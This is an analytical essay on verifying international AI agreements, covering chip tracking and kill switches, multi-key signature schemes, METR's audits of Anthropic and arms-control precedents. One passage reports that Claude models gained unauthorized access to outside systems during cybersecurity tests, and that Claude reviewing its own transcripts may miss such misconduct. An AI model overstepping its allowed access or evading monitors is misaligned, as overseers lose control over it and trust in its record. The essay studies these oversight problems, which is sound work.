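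Network limits might work better, because a group of chips needs little outside communication to answer questions but must exchange huge numbers of corrections with other chips to help train a shared model. Suppose inspectors connect 128 chips with fast links but limit the group's outside connection to 1 megabyte per second, which is plenty for text. If the group were helping to train a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, sending one full set of corrections would take more than two days, and training normally needs many thousands of sets. Developers could compress the data or exchange it less often, so inspectors would need to set the limit with a wide margin. The group could also train a model by itself, but reaching 10²⁴ operations would take over seven months.

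### Two tasks and six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, combines these methods and divides verification into two tasks. The first is to check declared uses of large numbers of chips. Inspectors need to confirm that a model and its outputs came from the declared process, and that the model, data and code have the required properties. The second is to find undeclared uses, which means accounting for all the computing in known data centers and making sure that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips.

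Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle do both tasks alone, though some are much closer to being ready than others.

| Layer | What it does | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what a chip has run, for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but need much stronger protection against states |
| Network taps | Copy data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Need suitable devices, analysis methods and trusted computers |
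| Physical sensors | Measure power use, for example, to check that declared work adds up | Need suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and better analysis |
| Whistleblower programs | Let staff report violations confidentially | Ready to set up, but effectiveness is unclear |
| Interviews | Question staff and look for inconsistencies | Has precedents, but depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Uses spies, intercepted signals and hacking | In use for other purposes, but hard for third states to check |

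They think states will probably be able to evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three layers, whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence, need less preparation, but a state that can keep its staff loyal or frightened may defeat the first two. Intelligence favors countries with large spy agencies, so smaller members might have to trust a great power's account of what it found.

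More layers don't automatically make enforcement easier. Suppose each layer independently catches half of all violations and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If members act on any single alarm, they catch 98 percent of violations but have a false-alarm rate of 26 percent. If they wait for two layers to agree, they catch 89 percent with a false-alarm rate of about 3 percent. In the earlier example of a repeated agreement, with δ = 0.9, waiting for the second alarm would raise the largest temptation the group could deter from 1.9 to about 6. These figures assume independent errors, but one flaw in a chip could disable several technical layers at once.

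### Information and punishment

With location tracking alone, somebody still has to decide on a penalty and impose it. Remote disabling removes most of that work, because whoever controls it can stop or slow a chip from a distance, at almost no expense and without anyone's help. An enforcer with that power depends much less on the group than the specialist in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model does.

Chip designers could enable remote disabling in two ways. With a kill switch, a chip runs until it receives an order to stop, so its owner may be able to protect it by disconnecting it. With a license, a chip stops unless it regularly receives new permission. A disconnected chip then stops when its permission runs out, and whoever issues the permission can punish an owner by not renewing it.

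### What the United States requires

US lawmakers have so far sought information about chips, not the ability to disable them remotely. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to combat the smuggling of advanced AI chips. It would require exporters to build in or arrange a "chip security mechanism" and report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

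The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also listed periodic on-site audits and certifications from American companies that control the chips, so the mechanism need not be a signal from the chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism and lets the department choose which one. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill asks for "periodic" audits but not surprise visits, so a smuggler might have time to move chips back before the inspectors arrive.

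As of December 4, 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott had just agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the other bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

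The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars anyone from reading the bill "as requiring" a mechanism that could hinder a chip, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip outside an approved area. Supporters say the bill forbids kill switches, but that clause alone would not prevent a company from adding such a mechanism voluntarily or a later Congress from requiring one.

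The industry's position has changed quickly. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", a claim that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* disputed. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

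On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips when the US Bureau of Industry and Security audits them. Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain what would happen to a customer who refused. According to Voltgrid News, the tool's signed reports work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, and a well-resourced adversary might be able to make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

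Location checks also miss remote use. A Chinese company could rent a chip that never leaves Malaysia, and the chip would pass every location check. The Commerce Department has separate rules on remote access, which Nvidia says it is applying worldwide.

Under this arrangement, a neocloud in Malaysia supplies information to a regulator in Washington and gets no comparable information about American data centers. It can't overrule or replace the regulator. But it can still buy different chips. The regulator's penalties, such as refusing future export licenses, also take time and don't stop the chips already in its racks. A remote switch would let the regulator disable those chips immediately, which would put the neocloud much closer to living under a central ruler.

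### China's objections and the move to other hardware

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either function.

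Nvidia denied it and promised "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in November 2025 news reports said the government had told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips. When Congress moved to add the chip bills to the defense bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

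Suspicion alone can drive a buyer away. Suppose a foreign chip is worth 100 to a data center over its lifetime and a domestic one is worth 70. Losing the foreign chips during a crisis would cost another 1,000 per chip, because essential services would fail. The domestic chip is then the better choice if the buyer sees more than a 3 percent chance of a shutdown. Even a truthful denial that the chips have a remote switch won't help the seller much if the buyer can't inspect the design.

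Fear of tracking may not have caused China's shift. China had wanted its own chip industry for years, and the United States had blocked sales of the H20 between April and July 2025. Concern about a hidden switch may have been sincere, a useful argument for buying domestic chips, or both. The US restrictions gave Chinese buyers a strong reason to find other suppliers even if no chip had a tracker.

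If buyers do leave, the tracker can monitor fewer chips. A registry of American chips doesn't cover Chinese ones, and a threat to disable American chips has no effect on a country that doesn't use them. Buyers' ability to leave therefore limits the tracker's power, much as citizens' ability to leave a bad authority did in the laboratory. But China can leave far more easily than a small country with no chip industry, so one-sided tracking might lose its power over the strongest rival and keep it over weaker states.

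### Sharing control of the switch

A treaty that covered every country's chips would make switching suppliers a less useful way to escape controls. The MIRI draft would track all new chip production. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and other states could join later. A technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification, and the two countries would also keep independent means of checking each other.

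Scher and colleagues list sanctions, visa bans, export controls and, if necessary, disruption of dangerous AI projects as ways to enforce the treaty. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to chips while the coalition worked on tamper-resistant controls inside them. If those controls included remote disabling and both governments had to approve its use, neither could use it against the other, but they could agree to use it against a third country. Enforcement could therefore be distributed between the council's two members while everyone else faced something close to central rule. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some authoritarian risk, but they think the current path creates more.

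Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed a different arrangement in a January 2025 essay, *d/acc: one year later*. Industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it run only with a weekly signature from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. Buterin proposed this in case making people legally liable for harm from AI was not enough. He wanted the world to be able to cut available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

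The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies could not keep one country's chips running while stopping another's. This makes Buterin's scheme a poor way to punish a single cheat, since it would stop all the honest users too. It also makes the scheme harder to abuse than a conventional kill switch, which the US government could use against one company and the council might use against one country.

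### How many signatures to require

Any scheme with several keys needs a rule for how many holders must sign. Suppose five bodies hold keys to a conventional kill switch. Each has a 10 percent chance of signing an unjustified order, perhaps because a government has captured it, and a 10 percent chance of refusing to sign a justified one. If they act independently, the risks are as follows.

| Signatures required | Unjustified shutdown succeeds | Justified shutdown fails |
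|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five bodies to sign means no single body can disable a chip or block a penalty. If one signature were enough, one captured body could disable anyone's chips, and if all five had to sign, any one of them could protect a friend from any penalty.

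Buterin's scheme reverses the risks because chips need its signatures to keep running. All three bodies must sign, so any one of them can stop the world's licensed AI hardware by refusing. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing without good reason, the chance of an unjustified stop is 27 percent. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce that to 2.8 percent, but then a single body that saw a real danger could not stop the chips by itself. Requiring all three makes sense if failing to stop the chips in a real emergency would be much worse than stopping them unnecessarily.

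These numbers hold only if the bodies are independent. A government that controls three of the five keys in the first example controls the switch by itself. Baker and colleagues also recommend that, when a verification device can be used for enforcement, several parties be required to approve any enforcement action.

The all-or-nothing rule discourages abuse only if a body that refuses to sign would also stop its own supporters' chips. A country that had already moved to unlicensed hardware could pressure one of the three bodies to refuse, which would shut down its rivals' data centers but not its own.

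## Audits of AI systems and who checks the auditor

A chip's signed reports can help show where it is and what it has run. But many claims about AI concern the system itself, such as whether it would deceive the people in charge of it, and checking those requires evidence from inside the company that built it. In an audit, an outsider examines that evidence and reports on it. First someone states a claim, then the company grants access, the auditor runs tests and reaches a judgment, and someone publishes the result.

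The Berkeley nonprofit METR, which tests advanced AI models, published three examinations of the AI developer Anthropic in October and November 2026. They show who has influence at each step of an audit.

### What METR checked and what it could see

Two of the three examinations started from claims that Anthropic had written. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes numbered claims, including that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) Such claims are hard to audit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies do not yet make standardized claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

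METR's access varied widely. For their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. For the much deeper November work, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

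METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal data on their training. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on the company's records and its employees' accounts.

### How METR reached its judgments

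The main question in November was how much faster Anthropic had been improving its models. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many tests, METR estimated that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

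METR reported the whole range, from 1.1 to 2.9. An auditor could have published only the lowest figure to reassure the public, or only the highest to alarm it, without falsifying anything. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusions about risk but was less satisfied with the case for them. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In its *Review of the "Risks from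 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR likewise accepted that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

An auditor can find faults in a company's evidence even when it agrees with the conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's earlier risk report based only on the evidence presented there. Other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, led it to agree that the risk was very low.

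### What the public could see

Anthropic could veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. In November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did so because the details could help other AI developers move faster.

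The public and private versions of the August report also differed in tone, which only someone with both could have noticed. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

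Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. The need to protect such details is a problem for an agreement to slow AI development, because the companies with the strongest reason to check a rival's evidence could also use it to catch up. METR's public verdict gives these companies a shared finding to respond to, but they cannot redo the analysis if they doubt it.

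The table shows who had influence at each step of METR's work. The last column is inferred from the other two columns and lists powers that a government could take.

| Step | Anthropic | METR | A government could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Wrote the risk report | Judged whether the evidence supported it | Prescribe claims that every company must make |
| Access | Chose what to share and could decline requests | Could ask for data and interviews | Give auditors a legal right to records |
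| Tests | Supplied most of the data | Chose the methods | Set minimum tests |
| Judgment | Could comment on the draft in October | Reached its own conclusions | Define how much risk is too much |
| Publication | Could redact, and in October veto | Could disclose redactions | Require publication or a full private copy |

### An auditor who needs permission

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR continuing access much like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research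 center that also hosts some of those employees.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it did get free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Its published criticisms are some evidence that these ties have not made it timid, but outsiders cannot tell whether an auditor without them would have been harsher.

The more serious objection seems to be that the company can revoke the auditor's access. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's enforcer does its job because the group will stop supporting it otherwise. METR depends on the company it is examining for access, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with that company. A bank supervisor has legal authority, so it can do its job even when the bank doesn't want it there. Expelling METR would do Anthropic some harm, since people would ask what it was hiding, but that pressure works only if customers, rivals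 or governments react.

Honest cooperation also makes an auditor's job much easier. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR did not expect its practices at the time to work against a developer trying to game the review.

### The White House commitments

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on in December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee, which will review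 whether the company is keeping to the accord.

Each company therefore appoints its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm to audit controls that the firm had helped design, or agree on a scope that left out the largest risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these points open.

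The standards for the controls are also internal. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they cover matters such as keeping models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. The board committee oversees the auditor's findings and the company's response. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish those findings or share them with the government or the other five companies, and auditors have no deadline for finishing.

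Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the bargain as "police yourselves". Self-policing is not distributed enforcement, because a company that never sees its rivals' audits can't punish the violations they report.

The administration has considered making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A binding accord would favor central control if the audit findings went only to the government, because officials would then know more about all six companies than any company knew about the others. If every signatory received at least the verdicts, the companies could respond to one another's failures.

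### How rivals could share an automated inspector

Harack proposes agreed tests on private data. Suppose, for example, the United States and China each promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. They write a program that reads a developer's training records and answers only "yes" or "no". Experts from both countries examine the code, and each side records a fingerprint of the finished program, a short number that would change if anyone altered a single character.

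The developer then runs the program on its own records inside a protected part of a chip that even the machine's owner can't look into. The chip signs a message containing the answer and the program's fingerprint. The other country checks the signature and confirms that the fingerprint matches, so it knows which program ran without seeing the records. Recent Nvidia chips support this technique, called confidential computing. Harack points out that a human inspector remembers other things they saw, whereas code can keep only the answer.

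The developer could still cheat by giving the program false records. To detect this, Harack would have the hardware produce a cryptographic commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the data, during the original computation. Later, in a secure data center that both countries oversee, the program would check that the records match the commitment before examining them.

Some tests also have to stay secret from the developer. A test of whether a model could help make biological weapons might contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who saw the questions in advance could train the model to pass. So the auditor and the developer would both read the code, but the auditor wouldn't see the model and the developer wouldn't see the questions.

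The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this kind of mutual privacy. Harack says they showed how several organizations could inspect code together and then run it on private data from more than one of them. He thinks companies and government institutes could use the approach at scale today, and that it could let outside auditors examine a model's training data and inner workings. At present, most evaluators can only ask a model questions and read its replies.

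All three participants in the demonstration wanted it to succeed, so it is good evidence that willing partners can make such an inspector work, but weaker evidence about what would happen if one of them tried to cheat. Harack has doubts about using today's tools for state secrets, but he thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models.

A rival that could repeatedly ask whether a training run exceeded a limit, changing the limit each time, would soon learn the run's exact size, because twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one value among a million. The parties therefore have to agree in advance on which questions can be asked and how often. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* recommends defining a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check while developers withhold their models, training data and customer data.

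Secrecy also makes false accusations harder to contest. If the program wrongly reports a violation, the accused developer can find the mistake in its own records, but it can't show anyone else without revealing the secrets the program was meant to protect. An agreement might let the developer appeal to a small panel, approved by both countries, that could see more than the program's answer.

### Code that both sides have read can still deceive

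A shared inspector is safe only if the experts who read its code would notice a flaw hidden in it. Assadi's account of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest gives reason to doubt that they would, because entrants had to hide a flaw in warhead-checking code that experts would read.

A flaw like this can be very small. For example, two files in a program may set different byte lengths for the same number, so that one part of the program misreads what another part has written. Each file looks correct on its own. If someone did find the flaw, the country that wrote it could plausibly call it a mistake.

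The contest does not show how often such a trick would succeed in a treaty, where each country could spend years on a few hundred lines of code. Instead of relying on reading the code, it would be safer for each country to write its own version and run both on the same data. If one version contained a trick, the two answers would usually differ. A country could also cause disagreements on purpose to stall the process, so the parties would need a way to settle them.

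Mathematical proof is stronger still. Programmers can write down exactly what a program should do and prove that the code does it, which would rule out many hidden flaws. But the proof does not cover mistakes in the written requirements, and it may not cover the software that translates the code into machine instructions or the chip that runs them.

### Whether a weaker party could check the result

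*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 2026) discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. The names suggest that oversight relies on people and institutions, proof on evidence that others can check for themselves, and infrastructure on devices built into data centers. The table uses those meanings, and its last two columns are inferences about a country or company with little money and few experts of its own.

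| Approach | Example | What a weaker party has to trust | Whether it could check the result itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | An auditor studies records and interviews staff | The auditor, and the company's choice of records | Only if it can send an auditor of its own |
| Proof-based | Agreed code runs on private data and gives a signed answer | The code, the chip and the link to the real data | Partly, with a few experts |
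| Infrastructure-based | Devices in a data center record or limit what chips do | Whoever made, installed and maintains the devices | Only if it can inspect or supply some of them |

Oversight is the most flexible approach, because an auditor who hears something odd in an interview can follow it up. It also makes a weaker party depend more on other people's word than the other approaches do. A small country is unlikely to persuade a leading American or Chinese developer to admit its inspectors for eleven weeks. It could join other countries in appointing a shared auditor, which would give it some say in whether that auditor kept the job.

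Cryptographic proof reduces the advantage of large countries in one respect, because checking a signature takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary laptop. A small country could also hire several specialists to read the code. But a valid signature is only as trustworthy as the chip that made it, and very few countries can examine an advanced chip for hidden flaws. Proof also works only for questions precise enough to put into code, such as whether a training run exceeded a size limit. It cannot show that a model is unlikely to act against its developers.

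Devices in data centers could give inspectors a continuous record. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that copies and analyzes network traffic and controls what information can leave. Rivals would not need chips they both trusted, but they would still have to trust the monitoring equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that states could verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. The United States and China could each build or take apart the devices. Other countries would probably have to accept what those two agreed on, unless the agreement let any member choose a few devices at random and have a laboratory of its choice examine them.

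A weaker party that can check a result may still be unable to act on it. But it could publish its findings, which would make it harder for stronger members to ignore or invent a violation.

### When most parties rely on one company's AI

AI makes it possible to audit far more material than people could read. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Reviewing those at five minutes each would take one person about 380 years of full-time work.

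The review, in which Claude checked Claude's transcripts, found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. This is less reassuring than the same result from an equally capable but unrelated model would be, because a model that does not recognize some kind of misconduct as wrong might both commit it and fail to flag it when reviewing transcripts.

If most members of an AI agreement used one company's model to audit everyone, they would all receive the same findings, which would make it easier to respond together. But they would also miss the same violations, and a developer that learned to fool the model could fool all of them at once. The company could stop serving a member or change the model without warning, and its government could press it to do either, as Washington did with satellite companies. Members also couldn't rely on the model to audit the company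 that made it.

Using several auditors with different models would reduce the power of any one company, because no single supplier could hide violations from the whole group or accuse a member without the others being able to check. It would also catch more violations, but shared errors limit the gain, as they do for observers who rely on the same images. Suppose each of three models misses 10 percent of violations, and half of those are violations every model would miss, perhaps because the models learned from similar data. Together, the three still miss about 5 percent, and adding more models barely helps.

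Using different models would not help with evidence that never reached them. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed other transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. The company found those, and the fourth incident, in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. No AI could have found that incident by rereading the original 141,000. An auditor with the right to search the company's files might have found it, whichever model the auditor used.

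## What arms control shows about turning detection into penalties

An auditor's finding has no effect unless someone acts on it. States have had the same problem with arms control treaties for decades, and inspectors have sometimes exposed a violation years before anyone was penalized for it. Treaties also differ in who may inspect whom, which affects whether members can enforce them as equals.

### Who inspects whom

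Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden keep a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026, more than 20 teams spent two days using it to study AI governance, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*. One team's paper, *Who Watches?* by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examines who does the inspecting under 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements.

In two-party treaties, 58 of 61 mechanisms provide for party-on-party inspection, in which one member inspects another with no international body between them. Of the other 38 mechanisms, which belong to treaties with more members, 53 percent are party-on-party, 26 percent rely on a body the treaty created, and 21 percent rely on an existing outside body.

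Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, describe how the parties to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty inspected each other. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A side that mistreated the other's inspectors could expect its own to be mistreated in return.

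That arrangement is hard to extend to a large group. If each of the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention inspected all the others, they would need 37,056 separate inspection arrangements. Leklem and Maheshwari add that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. They also found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as always-on cameras, eight to nine times as often as party-on-party inspectors do. This suggests that cheaper automated monitoring may suit international bodies especially well, but those bodies may use cameras mainly because they have so many sites to cover.

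Institutional bodies have their largest role in challenge inspections, which a member demands because it suspects a violation. Chennery and colleagues found that these bodies are responsible for 9 of 13 challenge verifications but only 21 percent of all mechanisms. If each challenge verification is a separate mechanism, about 43 percent of the institutional mechanisms are for challenges, compared with 5 percent of the party-on-party ones.

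The data record what treaties provide for, so a right that nobody has ever used counts as much as a weekly inspection. The counts are also small. Reclassifying three of the nine challenge verifications would remove the institutional majority, and one detailed treaty can account for many of the mechanisms. Two days left little time to check the coding, and Leklem and Maheshwari put the same 99 mechanisms in 33 treaties instead of 31. A few coding errors would not change the lopsided result for two-party treaties, but the result for challenges is much less secure.

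### Thorough inspection does not guarantee a lasting treaty

Two-party treaties also tend to have the most thorough verification. In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections start automatically. The three highest scores went to treaties between Washington and Moscow: START I (58.7), New START (56.8) and the INF Treaty (53.7). The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.8. Miars and colleagues chose the weights themselves, so the exact ranking means little. They suggest, plausibly, that the Washington–Moscow treaties scored highest because each superpower wanted rigorous checks on the other and was strong enough to insist on them.

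The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran ranked fourth (48.8). Under that deal, inspectors checked only Iran's nuclear program, so thorough verification does not require equality between states. A group of powerful states can also demand it from a weaker one.

These treaties ended despite thorough verification. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and Russia denied it. After years of argument the United States left the treaty in 2019, which freed Russia from the limits too. Ending cooperation in this way is the penalty in the simple repeated game. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor.

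### Whether inspected states can contest a finding

Most arms control agreements have no independent inspection. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their strongest form of oversight. Some have independent verification, others rely on states' own reports or only let members raise concerns, and nearly 40 percent have no oversight.

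A team at a separate AI safety hackathon coded 128 agreements from the same database differently, scoring them on access (the authority to inspect), recourse, and burden (the work of reporting and complying). Access and burden rose almost together, while recourse lagged behind both. Inspection and heavy duties were concentrated in two-party agreements. Agreements with more parties gave members more opportunities to consult but weaker powers to inspect.

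If the trend is real, better monitoring under AI treaties could expose members to more accusations without giving them more ways to answer. But the hackathon teams had only 48 hours, and scoring recourse takes judgment. For example, a right to complain at an annual meeting is much weaker than a right to have another laboratory test the evidence. Counting clauses can also miss informal recourse, such as the Soviet Union's ability to treat American inspectors as the Americans treated Soviet inspectors. The trend is too uncertain to rely on heavily, and individual treaties are better evidence of who bears the burden of inspection.

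### Unequal duties under the nuclear treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. All other members must promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The five have no such duty. They have volunteered some civilian sites for inspection, but not their weapons programs. In return for the other members' restraint, the five promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

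The IAEA's checks on the other members are extensive. Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the agency compares a state's own reports with inspection data and outside information, and reaches a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. Some facilities must list all their nuclear material by type, quantity and location. Software also collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and AI ranks the items by predicted relevance before analysts confirm or discard them.

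States can also give the IAEA information about other states. This helps it find secret sites, but a country with spy satellites can supply far more than one without them. So even if the inspectorate is neutral, powerful members may have more influence over where it looks.

A non-nuclear state benefits from accepting inspection because it reassures neighbors that might otherwise seek nuclear weapons. But the bargain has given some states a reason to stay out. India refused to join the NPT, which it called discriminatory, and tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their usual requirement that a buyer accept inspection of its whole nuclear program. The treaty's own members failed to agree on a final document at their 2026 review conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*.

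An AI treaty could repeat this division if it required inspections of every country's data centers except those of the leading AI powers. It would serve its main purpose less well than the NPT does, because the exempt states would be the ones building the most dangerous systems.

### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to all its members. They must declare and destroy their chemical weapons, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that they do. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any other. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

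On paper, this is a strong tool for equals, since the smallest member can send inspectors into the largest. But no member has used it. In its coverage of the dispute over the nerve agent poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, RFE/RL noted that no such inspection had ever taken place. In October 2021, 45 members sent Russia questions about the case. Russia replied with a 235-page document attacking their letter and some of Navalny's colleagues.

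Members have reasons to question a suspected violator without demanding an inspection. A few grams of nerve agent are easy to hide, and an inspection that found nothing would come close to officially clearing a guilty state. An accuser may have to reveal what its spies know, and it may face retaliation from the accused state and its allies. The other 191 members would benefit from a stronger treaty without taking these risks.

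### Syria's undeclared weapons

Syria's case shows that routine checks can expose a violation without a challenge inspection, and that little may happen as a result. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and inspectors soon doubted that it had declared everything. For instance, Syria said that one production facility had never made chemical weapons, but according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, a review of the evidence suggested that nerve agents had been produced or loaded into weapons there. The Times of Israel's *At UN, Western nations slam Syria for evading chemical weapons questions* reported that 20 of 24 issues with Syria's declaration remained unresolved.

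Syria also had protection in the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a penalty. In 2016 a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed Syrian government forces for several chlorine attacks. In February 2017, China and Russia, Syria's main military ally, vetoed sanctions over chemical weapons.

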